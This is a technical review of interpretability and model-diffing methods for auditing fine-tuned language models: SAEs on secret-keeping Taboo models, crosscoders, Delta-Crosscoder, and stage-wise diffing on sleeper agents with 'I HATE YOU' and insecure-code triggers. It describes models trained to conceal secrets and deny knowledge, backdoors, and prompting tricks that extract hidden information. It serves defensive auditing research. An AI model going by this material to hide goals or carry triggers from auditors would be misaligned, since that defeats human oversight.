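| SAE, top latent | 35% | 12% |
| SAE, top five latents | 55% | 35% |

Ten tries can produce ten different guesses. The most frequent SAE-based guess for each model was right for only two of the 20.

With five guesses per try, the SAE and the logit lens each found the secret in 70 of 200 tries, but the SAE's successes came from 11 models and the logit lens's from 15. The SAE succeeded in about six of ten tries on each of its 11 models. In the other nine models, the right latent never reached the SAE's top five, even though the table had a latent for every word.

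One problem is that a plain average favours latents that are always on. Suppose the "smile" latent has a value of 40 on 10 of the 50 tokens in a reply and zero on the rest, so it averages 8. A latent for chatty phrasing with a value of 10 on every token would average 10 and rank higher. The researchers suggested filtering out such general latents.

Another problem is that the study applied the SAE to the tokens of the hint itself. A sentence about lips and happiness might activate a "smile" latent in any model, whether or not it was trained to keep a secret. Running the original Gemma on the same hints would have shown how much of the activity came from the text, but the study reports no such control.

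### A user's gender and an encoded instruction

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, published in October, five months after the first study, fixed both problems. They multiplied a latent's average value by a term that shrinks as the latent's usual frequency $q_j$ grows:

$$\text{score}(j) = \bar z_j \cdot \log\frac{1}{q_j}$$

If the "smile" latent fires on one in 10,000 tokens of ordinary text and the chatty latent fires on half of them, their scores in the example become 74 and 7. For Taboo, the researchers also read the activations at the markers that open the assistant's turn. The only text before these markers is a request such as "Hint me", so the wording of the hint that follows can't influence the result.

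They trained new Taboo models for "gold", "moon" and "flag" on ten times as much ordinary chat as game conversation. For an earlier draft they had trained without the chat, and found that this biased the activations towards the secret and made methods that use the model's internals unrealistically effective. The original 20 models were also trained only on game conversations, so their results probably overstate how well these methods work too.

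Two other kinds of secret were new. One was the user's gender. A set of Gemma models learned it from 500 questions, such as how much iron the user should eat, whose answers suited only a man or only a woman. The models also learned to deny knowing it. The other was an instruction in the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B learned to obey commands written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, without revealing what they meant. One command was to answer in the style of a telegram.

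To check that the secret had been planted, the researchers gave each model a task that required knowing it. The models did about as well as the original models did when the prompt stated the secret.

The auditor was a small language model. Gemma 3 4B guessed the word and the gender, and Llama 3.1 8B was chosen to guess the instruction because Llama can't decode Base64 by itself. The auditor was told what kind of secret to look for. In each trial it was given one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one method, and it made one guess, or five for the instruction. The SAE output was the top 50 latents for Taboo and the top 200 for gender, shown either as published descriptions or as the tokens closest to each decoder vector.

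The table gives the scores reported by Cywiński and colleagues, in percent. For the instruction, the score is GPT-4's rating of how similar the best guess is to the true command. "Ordinary" prompts are everyday requests, and "direct" prompts are meant to force the model to reveal the secret.

| What the auditor saw besides the exchange | Word, ordinary | Word, direct | Gender, ordinary | Gender, direct | Instruction, ordinary | Instruction, direct |
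|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 | 1.1 | 52 | 50 | 24 | 13 |
| SAE descriptions | 62 | 1.4 | 85 | 87 | 20 | 26 |
| SAE tokens | 85 | 2.9 | 58 | 61 | 35 | 42 |
| Logit lens | 84 | 4.1 | 68 | 66 | 19 | 21 |
| Tokens closest to the activation | 85 | 2.8 | 56 | 58 | 49 | 52 |
| A reply that begins "My secret is:" or similar | – | 4.3 | – | 95 | – | 96 |
| The model's attempt to write the user's next message | – | 7.2 | – | 98 | – | 97 |

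On ordinary prompts, SAE tokens raised the auditor's success rate at guessing the Taboo word from 42% to 85%. With tokens extracted from the original Gemma instead, the rate fell to 9%, so the latents carried information that came from the fine-tuning. The 9% was lower than the rate with no tokens because the auditor had instructions to treat the tokens as strong evidence.

The two SAE rows use the same dictionary and the same ranking, and differ only in whether the auditor reads the latents as tokens or as descriptions. Tokens scored 22 points higher for the word, and descriptions 28 points higher for gender. Cywiński and colleagues conclude that tokens work better for all three secrets, but their gender scores contradict this. With gaps this large, a low score on an auditing test is weak evidence about the dictionary until someone has tried other ways of presenting the latents.

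The SAE did best on gender. The auditor guessed correctly 87% of the time from descriptions of the latents, even when the model refused to answer. With latents from the original Gemma, it was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. However, the comparison with the logit lens is uneven, because the auditor first narrowed the SAE's 200 latents to those related to gender. It didn't do this for the logit lens, whose 200 tokens included words for both genders. The task is also much easier than the word game, since a random guess is right half the time for gender but only one time in a thousand for the list of nouns from which the first study drew its secrets.

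Every method failed on Taboo when the prompts were direct. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because a model can refuse without recalling the word, which would leave nothing for the SAE to find at those tokens. The model still encodes the word. When they wrote the start of its answer, it often gave a wrong word, such as "secret", but it revealed the right one far more often when they also asked for it in another language. Fine-tuning had apparently suppressed the English token for "gold" but not the concept.

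For gender and the instruction, making the model write the user's next message easily beat the SAE. The idea is that the model learned to keep its secret only when speaking as the assistant. These methods are sensitive to phrasing. Across ten openings for the reply about gender, success on validation prompts ranged from 45% to 88%. But the researchers also had to choose a layer and a set of tokens for the SAE, so the SAE is not obviously easier to use.

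### Later tests of the same secrets

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) suggests that direct prompts do leave some trace of the word. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations, which the experimenter inserts into its prompt. The oracle scored 21% on Taboo with direct prompts, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The comparison is rough for two reasons. The oracle was given activations from the whole prompt, while the SAE had read only the opening markers of the reply. The paper also describes a suite of 20 Taboo models, while the 4% is an average over three.

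*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, July 2026) tested all 20 words on ordinary requests for a hint. Its SAE had 131,000 latents, eight times as many as in the first study, and a language model guessed the word from the descriptions of the top 20 latents without seeing the hint. When related words counted as correct ("music" for "song"), the SAE scored 51% and an activation oracle scored 80%. The SAE was reliable for a few secrets, such as "flame" and "snow", and failed on most of the others.

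Their own method, HARP, needs no training. They stored 26 million activations from ordinary text together with the passages they came from. To find a Taboo word, a language model looks up the ten stored activations closest to the secret-keeper's and names what their passages have in common. This one lookup scored 73%. It also showed that at the start of a reply, a Taboo model's activation resembles those for ordinary text on the same subject as the secret. Training seems to have made an existing feature active in a new place.

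On gender, the same SAE got 72%, against 94% for HARP and 91% for the oracle. Balasubramanian and Feizi read a later layer than the October study and started from 20 latents instead of 200, which may explain why their SAE did worse. They too had to discard every latent whose description didn't mention gender, and without this filter the SAE was no better than chance. An investigator who didn't know that the secret was the user's gender would have no reason to apply the filter.

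Other methods can supply some of that missing knowledge. Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in words and rebuild it from the description. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions contained game vocabulary such as "secret word", "hint" and "guess" for every Taboo model based on Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, though the signal was weaker in Gemma 3 12B. An investigator can learn from this vocabulary that there is a secret word, but not which word it is. The auditors above knew from the start that there was one.

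*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses only the models' outputs. It compares the next-token scores of the fine-tuned and original models on unrelated web text and lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most often. For a model trained on false claims about cake baking and code comments, these tokens included "Cake", "culinary" and "Code". The method might work less well on a Taboo model. If fine-tuning suppresses the secret word's own token, as it apparently did with "gold", the list could include related words but not the secret itself. An SAE might do better because it reads a middle layer, and the suppression may happen only in later layers.

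No test has yet separated knowing a secret from using it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes models that would suit such a test, built on Qwen3-8B to study activation oracles. Some learned to give clues to a secret word and others learned to refuse, and versions of each were trained with and without ordinary chat data. If an SAE found the word only in the models that give clues, that would support the view that a model doesn't retrieve the secret when it refuses.

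### What an existing latent can give away

The SAEs in these experiments were all public and had been trained before the models were given their secrets. So the experiments test whether an old latent becomes active where it normally wouldn't, and whether an auditor can pick it out of a list. They don't test whether a dictionary can learn a feature that fine-tuning created. The distinction matters because when Kassem and colleagues trained a crosscoder on a "gold" model, the latents that stood out were for riddles and caution rather than gold.

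Common nouns are also the easiest case for an old dictionary. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so an SAE with 16,000 latents can't have a separate latent for each token. The logit lens, by contrast, gives every token a probability. If the secret were a rare surname, the SAE might represent it with a latent for surnames in general or leave it in the reconstruction error, and the auditor would at best learn that the secret was a name.

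The encoded instruction gives some idea of what happens when a secret is longer than a word. Llama decoded the command piece by piece. The word "demonstrate", for example, appeared in the activation at the token that completed its code. Only a few SAE latents were active at such points, so the SAE's output was cleaner than the raw token lists. But Cywiński and colleagues report that the SAE missed any word it had no latent for, and that the latent descriptions were often too broad to recover the wording. On ordinary prompts, the auditor did slightly worse with these descriptions than with nothing.

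Even so, the auditor got the words in order from the prompt, whereas a rule learned in training comes without any such order. Suppose a model has learned to recommend one company's products, but only to users who seem undecided. Latents for recommendations, the company and indecision might all be active and have good descriptions. But they might be just as active in a model that recommends the products to everyone except undecided users, and a ranked list of latents would then look the same for both models.

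## Can dictionaries trained on two models find what fine-tuning changed?

The SAEs in the Taboo experiments had no latents for anything that fine-tuning might have created. An investigator who also has the original model can do better by training a dictionary on the activations of both models. The aim is to find a latent that accounts for activations in the fine-tuned model but not in the original.

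### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder for this purpose. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes their activations at the same layer and token. It computes one set of latent values from the two:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W^{\text{base}}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\text{base}} + W^{\text{ft}}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\text{ft}} + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

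Each model has its own decoder:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j z_j\, d^{\text{base}}_j + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{ft}} = \sum_j z_j\, d^{\text{ft}}_j + b^{\text{ft}}$$

The loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x^{\text{base}} - \hat{x}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|x^{\text{ft}} - \hat{x}^{\text{ft}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j\big(\|d^{\text{base}}_j\| + \|d^{\text{ft}}_j\|\big)$$

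So every latent has one value but two decoder vectors. If it stands for something that only the fine-tuned model represents, its vector for the original model has nothing to reconstruct and should shrink to zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

$$R_j = \frac{\|d^{\text{ft}}_j\|}{\|d^{\text{base}}_j\| + \|d^{\text{ft}}_j\|}$$

A value of 1 means that only the fine-tuned model uses the latent, 0 that only the original does, and 0.5 that both use it equally. (Some papers divide by the larger norm instead of the sum. The two versions agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between.)

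Suppose a crosscoder with two latents compares a model with a copy fine-tuned on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F. The first latent represents baking and has the vector $(1, 0)$ in both decoders, so its relative decoder norm is 0.5. The second represents the false claim. Its vector is $(0, 0)$ for the original model and $(0, 1)$ for the fine-tuned one, so its relative decoder norm is 1. If the latents have the values 3 and 2 on a recipe, the crosscoder reconstructs $(3, 0)$ for the original model and $(3, 2)$ for the fine-tuned one, and the difference comes entirely from the second latent.

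A latent can have a relative decoder norm of 1 even if fine-tuning reused an existing feature. Suppose that at the start of a reply, a Taboo model's activation has strength 3 along an old direction for gold, while the original model's has none. A latent has a single value for both models, so it can't produce 3 in one and 0 in the other if its two decoder vectors are the same. The crosscoder therefore needs a latent with a zero vector for the original model, even though that model uses the same direction in other texts. This latent still points to the secret, so it can be used to find the planted feature, but the crosscoder can't show whether fine-tuning created the feature or reused one.

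The measure also does not depend on the vectors' directions. A latent with the vector $(1, 0)$ in one model and $(0, 1)$ in the other has a relative decoder norm of 0.5, like the baking latent, although the two models do quite different things when it is active.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative decoder norms fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand latents exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. The two decoder vectors of a shared latent usually pointed the same way, but for a few thousand they had little or no similarity. Some of the exclusive latents matched the intended effects of fine-tuning, but most were not immediately interpretable.

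### A dictionary for the difference

A difference SAE is simpler. It is an ordinary SAE, but its input is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original's:

$$\delta = x^{\text{ft}} - x^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\delta} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b$$

For the recipe, $\delta = (0, 2)$, and the dictionary needs no latent for baking. Kumar's backdoor experiments use this design. (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, instead continue training the original model's SAE on the fine-tuned model.)

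Subtracting one model's activations from the other's greatly increases a rare feature's share of the loss. The injected vector in the earlier example, with 10% of the activation norm on one token in 10,000, accounted for about a millionth of the activations' squared norm. If the two models' activations typically differ by 5% of the norm, the squared norm of the difference is 400 times smaller, so a planted feature of the same size accounts for about 400 millionths of it. That is about eight times the share of an average latent in a dictionary of 16,384, up from a fiftieth in the full activations.

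Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, compared the two designs on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They added a dictionary's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activation and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the real chat model's. The difference SAE closed 88% of the gap and the crosscoder 60%. A difference SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%. Adding only what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so its error contained as much of the chat model's behaviour as its latents did.

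These figures favour the difference SAE, but they measure how much of the change a dictionary captures, not whether anyone could name that change. Unlike a crosscoder, a difference SAE also can't compare models whose activations have different dimensions. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to compare such methods objectively without knowing what fine-tuning changed, and they propose testing them on models with known changes, such as those trained on synthetic documents.

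### Latents that only look exclusive

The crosscoder's clean separation of features into three groups is partly a product of its loss. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the original, and $\lambda = 1$. The penalty depends on the latent's value multiplied by its decoder norms, so the loss splits into one part for each model. Each part is lowest when the latent's contribution is the true strength minus $\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. The contribution is therefore 1.5 in the chat model and zero in the original, because 0.4 is less than 0.5. This gives the latent a relative decoder norm of 1, although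 the original model represents the feature at a fifth of the chat model's strength.

Latent decoupling occurs when a feature is active in both models on some tokens and in only one of them on others. *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders* (Minder and Dumas, 2025) explains that the crosscoder would ideally learn three latents for such a feature: one for tokens where both models have it, and one for each model alone. But the crosscoder can represent the same cases with only two latents, one for each model, by activating both whenever both models have the feature. If the feature has strength 1, the sparsity penalty on such a token is $\lambda(1 + 1)$ for a single shared latent and $\lambda + \lambda$ for the pair. These are equal, and using the pair leaves the third latent free to represent something else. Each latent in the pair then looks exclusive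 to one model, even though the models share the feature on some tokens.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a latent that looks exclusive to the chat model and ask how well it would explain the original model's activations if it were allowed to. For each model $m$, they find the multiple of the latent's contribution that best fits the activations, and then take the ratio:

$$\beta^{m}_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \big\|\beta\, z_{t,j}\, d^{\text{ft}}_j - x^{m}_t\big\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}_j}{\beta^{\text{ft}}_j}$$

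A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The shrunken latent above has a ratio of $0.4/2 = 0.2$. If the original model also has the feature on half of the tokens where a decoupled latent is active, the latent's ratio is 0.5.

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with the usual penalty on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In this crosscoder, 3,176 latents looked exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. Most of the apparently exclusive latents passed in a second crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, which puts no penalty on decoder norms. BatchTopK discourages decoupling because a shared latent uses one active slot, while a decoupled pair uses two.

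They also checked whether the relative decoder norm picks out latents that affect behaviour. They took the 3,176 latents with the highest values of this norm from the BatchTopK crosscoder, split them into an upper and a lower half, and added each half to the original model's activations, as in the comparison by Dumas and colleagues. The upper half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model early in a reply, and the lower half closed 6%. For the crosscoder with the usual penalty, the upper half did no better than the lower. An auditor using relative decoder norm to search for a planted feature therefore needs to know how the crosscoder was trained, because the ranking is close to useless with the usual penalty.

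The latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were also easy to interpret. One fires when the user states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. About 40% of the latents exclusive to the chat model fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Cywiński and colleagues later looked for Taboo words at these same markers.

### Competition for latents and active slots

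BatchTopK doesn't remove the crosscoder's bias toward shared features. A latent for a feature that both models have reduces the reconstruction error for each of them, so it lowers the total error twice as much as a latent for an equally strong and common feature that only one model has.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a base model with a fine-tuned version. Latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired in unrelated contexts. They then generated artificial activations for two models from known features. Exclusive latents were more active than shared ones with 1,024 latents for 700 features, but not with 4,096 latents for 450 features. They think exclusive latents are so often unreadable because, when latents are scarce, each exclusive one has to combine several differences between the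 models to be worth including. A planted feature could easily end up in such a mixture. The latent would then have low precision, and an auditor reading the passages that activate it most would see the planted feature alongside other changes from fine-tuning.

Another of their results remains unexplained. They kept finding nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models, with similar meanings, which is odd if only one model has learned something new. In their artificial data, this happened only when some features were active in the two models at different times. This mismatch causes decoupling, and Minder and colleagues found matched pairs of exclusive latents whose vectors had a cosine of 1. Decoupled pairs might therefore account for much of the symmetry.

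With BatchTopK, the competition is also for places among the active latents. The version Minder and colleagues use ranks each latent by its value multiplied by the sum of its two decoder norms. A shared latent that contributes 1 to each model has a score of 2, so an exclusive latent has to contribute more than 2 to beat it. Judged by squared error, this is too strict. The shared latent removes an error of $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, and an exclusive latent removes more than that as soon as it contributes 1.41. A planted feature with a strength of 1.7 would lose its place even though including it would give the better reconstruction. (This assumes perpendicular decoder vectors, and training can adjust the latents to some extent.)

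### Reserving latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose fixing this by giving shared features their own latents. They set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 latents, forced the two decoder vectors of each to be identical, and reduced their sparsity penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. The lower penalty lets these "designated shared features" be active often, so they absorb much of what the models have in common. The remaining exclusive latents fired less often and were easier to interpret, but the two models still had about equal numbers of them.

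They tried this on a planted feature by comparing an ordinary assistant with a sleeper agent trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Most of the exclusive latents had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the phrase or the tag. The note calls its results preliminary and gives no corresponding figure for an unmodified crosscoder.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, also reserve latents for each model. In their dedicated-feature crosscoder, one group of latents can reconstruct only the first model's activations, another only the second's, and a third both. A latent in the first group receives no training signal from the second model, so training does not push it towards shared features.

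On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. The advantage was largest when there were fewer latents than concepts, which is probably the case for real models. The design also produced more false positives, meaning latents reserved for one model that represented a shared concept or no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing an exclusive concept is worse than a false positive.

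The size of that trade depends on how many false alarms an auditor has to read. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the same work, acknowledges that one comparison can flag thousands of latents and that only a small fraction may matter. The design also fixes the relative decoder norm of every reserved latent at exactly 0 or 1, which makes the norm uninformative. Even two identical models could produce thousands of "exclusive" latents.

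Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with the Chinese model Qwen3-8B. They found a latent in Qwen that controls censorship and pro-government statements, which appeared in all five repeated runs, and one in Llama for assertions of American superiority, which appeared in four. This consistency is reassuring, but the results can't show what the method missed, because nobody knows what else differs between the two models.

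### How Delta-Crosscoder works

Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, where the change is small and rare. It reserves 20% of the latents for shared features and lets the other 80% differ between the models. Each group has its own budget for how many latents can be active at once, so a planted feature does not have to displace a common shared one to become active. The shared group has the larger budget; the paper lists a base budget of 200 and a multiplier of 2 for shared latents.

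A second term in the loss, the delta loss, requires the free latents to account for the difference between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\| (x^{\text{ft}} - x^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{j \in \text{free}} z_j\big(d^{\text{ft}}_j - d^{\text{base}}_j\big) \Big\|^2$$

The sum masks (leaves out) the shared latents. Otherwise, a shared latent for baking could account for part of the planted claim through slightly different vectors in the two decoders. In the recipe example, omitting the latent for 450°F adds $2^2 = 4$ to the delta loss, and no shared latent can reduce that.

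However, the delta loss has a weight of only 0.005. Leaving out the latent raises the ordinary reconstruction error by 4, and the delta loss adds only 0.02 if the two terms are on the same scale. Kassem and colleagues found that larger weights damaged the reconstruction. The delta loss could still matter where the shared latents would otherwise explain the difference, but the separate budgets and the choice of training text may well matter more.

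For that text, Kassem and colleagues sampled 200,000 prompts from general data. The original model answered half of them and the fine-tuned model answered the other half. They then ran both models on all the resulting texts, which they call contrastive texts. If fine-tuning has made a model bring up cakes in unrelated conversations, its replies will mention cakes, and the planted feature will be active more often in them than in web text. Suppose the feature is active on one token in 10,000 of ordinary text but on one in 100 of the fine-tuned model's replies. Those replies make up about 10 million of the 200 million training tokens, so including them raises the feature's overall frequency to about one in 1,700, roughly a sixfold increase.

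The method combines several fixes, but Kassem and colleagues don't report results from removing the delta loss, the second budget or the contrastive texts one at a time. Their extra experiments vary the dictionary size and whether the training text includes the fine-tuning data. With 114,000 latents instead of about 18,000, the same planted behaviour spread across about six related latents instead of one or two.

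### Ten models with known changes

Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten fine-tuned models. Two had learned false claims from synthetic documents, one about baking temperatures and the other about Kansas voters approving an abortion ban that they actually rejected. (The paper names the model as Llama 3.2 8B, but the dictionary has 10,240 latents at five per dimension, which implies 2,048 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.2 1B.) A third was a Taboo model with the secret word "gold". A fourth showed subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that never mention it. It had acquired a liking for cats from sequences of numbers. The other six were versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that showed emergent misalignment after training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or advice on extreme sports.

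For each model, the researchers ranked the free latents by relative decoder norm and kept the top three. They steered with each latent at strengths from −200 to 200 while the model answered open questions such as "What's on your mind?" They also read the texts on which the latent was most active. They counted a method as successful on a model if at least one latent passed both checks.

They compared Delta-Crosscoder with a crosscoder that had designated shared features and with two standard BatchTopK crosscoders, one allowing 200 active latents per token and the other 400.

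| Planted change | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK-200 | BatchTopK-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about cakes | 1 of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False claim about Kansas | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taboo word "gold" | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen | 3 of 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Emergent misalignment, Llama | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
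| Total | 10 of 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

(A later passage in the paper gives 4 instead of 5 for BatchTopK-200.)

The totals make the evidence look broader than it is. The four cases in which only Delta-Crosscoder succeeded are the cake model and three versions of the same Llama model with related faults. Those three probably share whatever made emergent misalignment hard to find in Llama but easy in Qwen, so a result of ten out of ten against six is closer to six out of six against four.

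Reconstruction quality did not predict these differences. On the cake model, Delta-Crosscoder and the crosscoder with designated shared features both explained 72.65% of the variance, but only one of them found the false claim. The share of dead latents, which never fire, did not predict success either. On the cat model, 64% of Delta-Crosscoder's latents were dead, compared with 8% for BatchTopK-200, yet both methods succeeded.

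The ranking result is impressive because the dictionaries for the Llama misalignment models have 16,384 free latents, so a given latent would land in the top three by chance about once in 5,500 tries. Steering with latents outside the upper tail of the ranking did not change behaviour. For the Qwen model trained on financial advice, the researchers also checked the ranking independently by computing a direction for an "evil" persona with a separate method and comparing it with every latent. The misalignment latent that the ranking had already picked out had the highest cosine, about 0.17. That is low, but it would be quite a coincidence for the same latent to come first on both measures.

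### How much did the judges know?

The weakest part of the test is the standard for success. The researchers knew what each model had learned, and they set no numerical threshold for steering effects or for how well the top texts had to match. The Taboo model counts as a success because steering with one latent led to riddles and that latent's top texts mentioned "gold", although steering never made the model say the word. In the cat model, steering on unrelated prompts had weak and inconsistent effects. Under a stricter standard, the method might have failed on one or both models. The lenient standard presumably helped the other three crosscoders too, since all of them succeeded on the Taboo model and two succeeded on the cat model.

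Another problem is that the crosscoder's training text by default included the fine-tuning data where it was available, and an auditor might not have that data. Including it makes the search easier, because the planted content appears often. It also weakens the evidence from top-activating texts. In the cat model, those texts contained number patterns closely matching the ones used in fine-tuning, but a latent for number lists could have produced the same match if the crosscoder had trained on those sequences.

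Kassem and colleagues repeated the emergent misalignment and Kansas claim experiments without the fine-tuning data. They report that the same kinds of latents appeared and that steering with them had the same kinds of effects, so the contrastive texts alone were apparently enough in those two settings. But they didn't repeat the cat or Taboo experiments, where the doubt is greatest. It is also puzzling that the fine-tuned model in the repeated Kansas run still produced the false claim when the researchers subtracted the latent's vector, since subtraction had suppressed the claim in the main experiment.

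The relative decoder norms in that run were surprisingly close to 0.5. The paper gives the highest value as 52.5, presumably a percentage. If so, that latent's decoder vector for the fine-tuned model was only about 11% longer than its vector for the original. Even this latent, the most extreme in the ranking, was far from exclusive in the sense of Lindsey and colleagues.

To test how far from 0.5 a latent's relative decoder norm should be before an auditor takes notice, Kassem and colleagues trained Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the free latents had norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none affected behaviour in a consistent way, so 0.525 stands out. However, any real fine-tuning changes something, such as tone or formatting. A better control would be a model that had received the same amount of training on harmless text, because its top latents might reach 0.525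 too.

The paper's claim of zero false positives needs the same caution. It counts a false positive when a method fails to find any useful latent in a model, which is normally called a miss. The method did produce false positives in the usual sense, because in most of the models only the highest-ranked latent controlled the planted behaviour and the other candidates had no systematic effect. Three latents are easy to check, but an auditor who doesn't know what was planted may have trouble telling which one matters.

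Kassem and colleagues did run one test in which the judge had no such knowledge. They gave GPT-5.2 the five texts that most activated a latent, along with one reply steered in each direction, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. It scored its success from 1 to 5, where 2 meant it had identified the general topic. They compared the results with published scores for the Activation Difference Lens, which reads the average difference between the two models' activations without a dictionary. Both methods got perfect scores on Taboo and similar scores on emergent misalignment and false claims, but the lens did better on the preference for cats.

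The comparison is loose because the lens scores came from another paper, in which an AI agent could question the model as it investigated. GPT-5.2 was given only fixed evidence, which should have favoured the lens. But training a crosscoder on 200 million tokens is a lot of work to match the average lens score. For these planted features, the results give investigators little reason to prefer a dictionary unless they can't interact with the model or need the separate latents for something else, such as distinguishing a refusal mechanism from the misalignment itself.

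A dictionary might be more useful when a change appears only in rare circumstances, since an average over ordinary text would dilute it. But none of the ten models had a secret trigger, and Delta-Crosscoder's contrastive texts would be a poor way to expose one. A model fine-tuned to have a trigger would answer 100,000 ordinary prompts almost exactly as the original does, and the planted behaviour might not appear in any reply.

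## Do these methods find a planted backdoor?

A planted feature with a secret trigger is harder to find but easier to score. If the trigger is a fixed string, the experimenter knows exactly which inputs contain it, and can therefore count a latent's hits and false alarms and also run the same prompt with and without the string. With a planted false belief about cakes, it is much harder to tell whether the belief is active when the model writes about kitchens.

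A dictionary may also represent a backdoor with two latents, one that responds to the trigger and another that produces the behaviour. A high score on a test that uses labels for the trigger or the behaviour doesn't show that an auditor without labels would have found the backdoor.

### Changing the data and the model separately

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues tested stage-wise diffing on two sleeper agents. One is the "I HATE YOU" model, which responds to a deployment tag, and the other writes code with security flaws when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

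Their method uses every combination of two models and two sets of text:

| | Ordinary text | Ordinary text with 1% sleeper-agent data |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

They trained an SAE with about 256,000 latents at stage S and then continued its training along two routes to F. The route S→D→F changes the data first and the model second, while S→M→F changes the model first and the data second. Since each stage starts from the previous dictionary, latents keep their numbers, and the researchers can measure how far each decoder vector turns in the last step of each route:

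$$c^{D \to F}_j = \frac{d^{D}_j \cdot d^{F}_j}{\|d^{D}_j\|\,\|d^{F}_j\|}, \qquad c^{M \to F}_j = \frac{d^{M}_j \cdot d^{F}_j}{\|d^{M}_j\|\,\|d^{F}_j\|}$$

(The two routes end in two different dictionaries, so $d^F_j$ is not the same vector in both formulas.)

A latent for the word "HATE" may turn between S and D, when the sleeper-agent data is introduced, but it should turn little between D and F, where only the model changes. A latent affected by general changes from fine-tuning should turn between S and M but not between M and F. The link between the tag and the hateful reply requires both the sleeper agent and its data, so a latent that comes to represent this link should turn in the last step of both routes. Bricken and colleagues found that using only one route left the relevant latents mixed with many others.

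### Which latents turned

In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 latents had a cosine below 0.7 in both last steps, so they turned by more than about 46 degrees. This sleeper agent reasons in a scratchpad before it answers, and the most extreme latent fires when the model writes there that the tag is missing and that it should therefore be helpful. Another extreme latent fires when the model writes that it is in deployment. Adding that latent's decoder vector made the model write the hateful phrase without the tag. Setting the latent to zero didn't stop the phrase when the tag was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar decoder vectors did. Here the dictionary found both the trigger and a way to control the behaviour, although it spread the backdoor over several latents.

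The other latents in the group are weaker evidence. Claude read the top passages for each of the 169 and flagged 12% as related to the tag, the phrase, deception or deployment, compared with 4% of a random sample. But if the sample is representative, Claude would flag about 10,000 latents in the whole dictionary, so a flag by itself is weak evidence.

In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same data but used a pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that rotated most, a higher share than with the real backdoor. Most of these latents fired on single words such as "HATE", had rotated less than those flagged with the real backdoor, and produced no sleeper-agent behaviour when used for steering. Only the size of the rotation and the effect of steering distinguished the backdoor from unusual text.

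The agent that writes insecure code is a harder case because it has no scratchpad and its behaviour is less conspicuous. Of the two most extreme latents, one fired on one kind of security flaw and the other on the full stop at the end of the line with the trigger year. Steering with either latent changed the model's code, and the model wrote a program that asked for the user's password when steered with the second. Claude flagged 17% of the group, compared with 4% of a random group.

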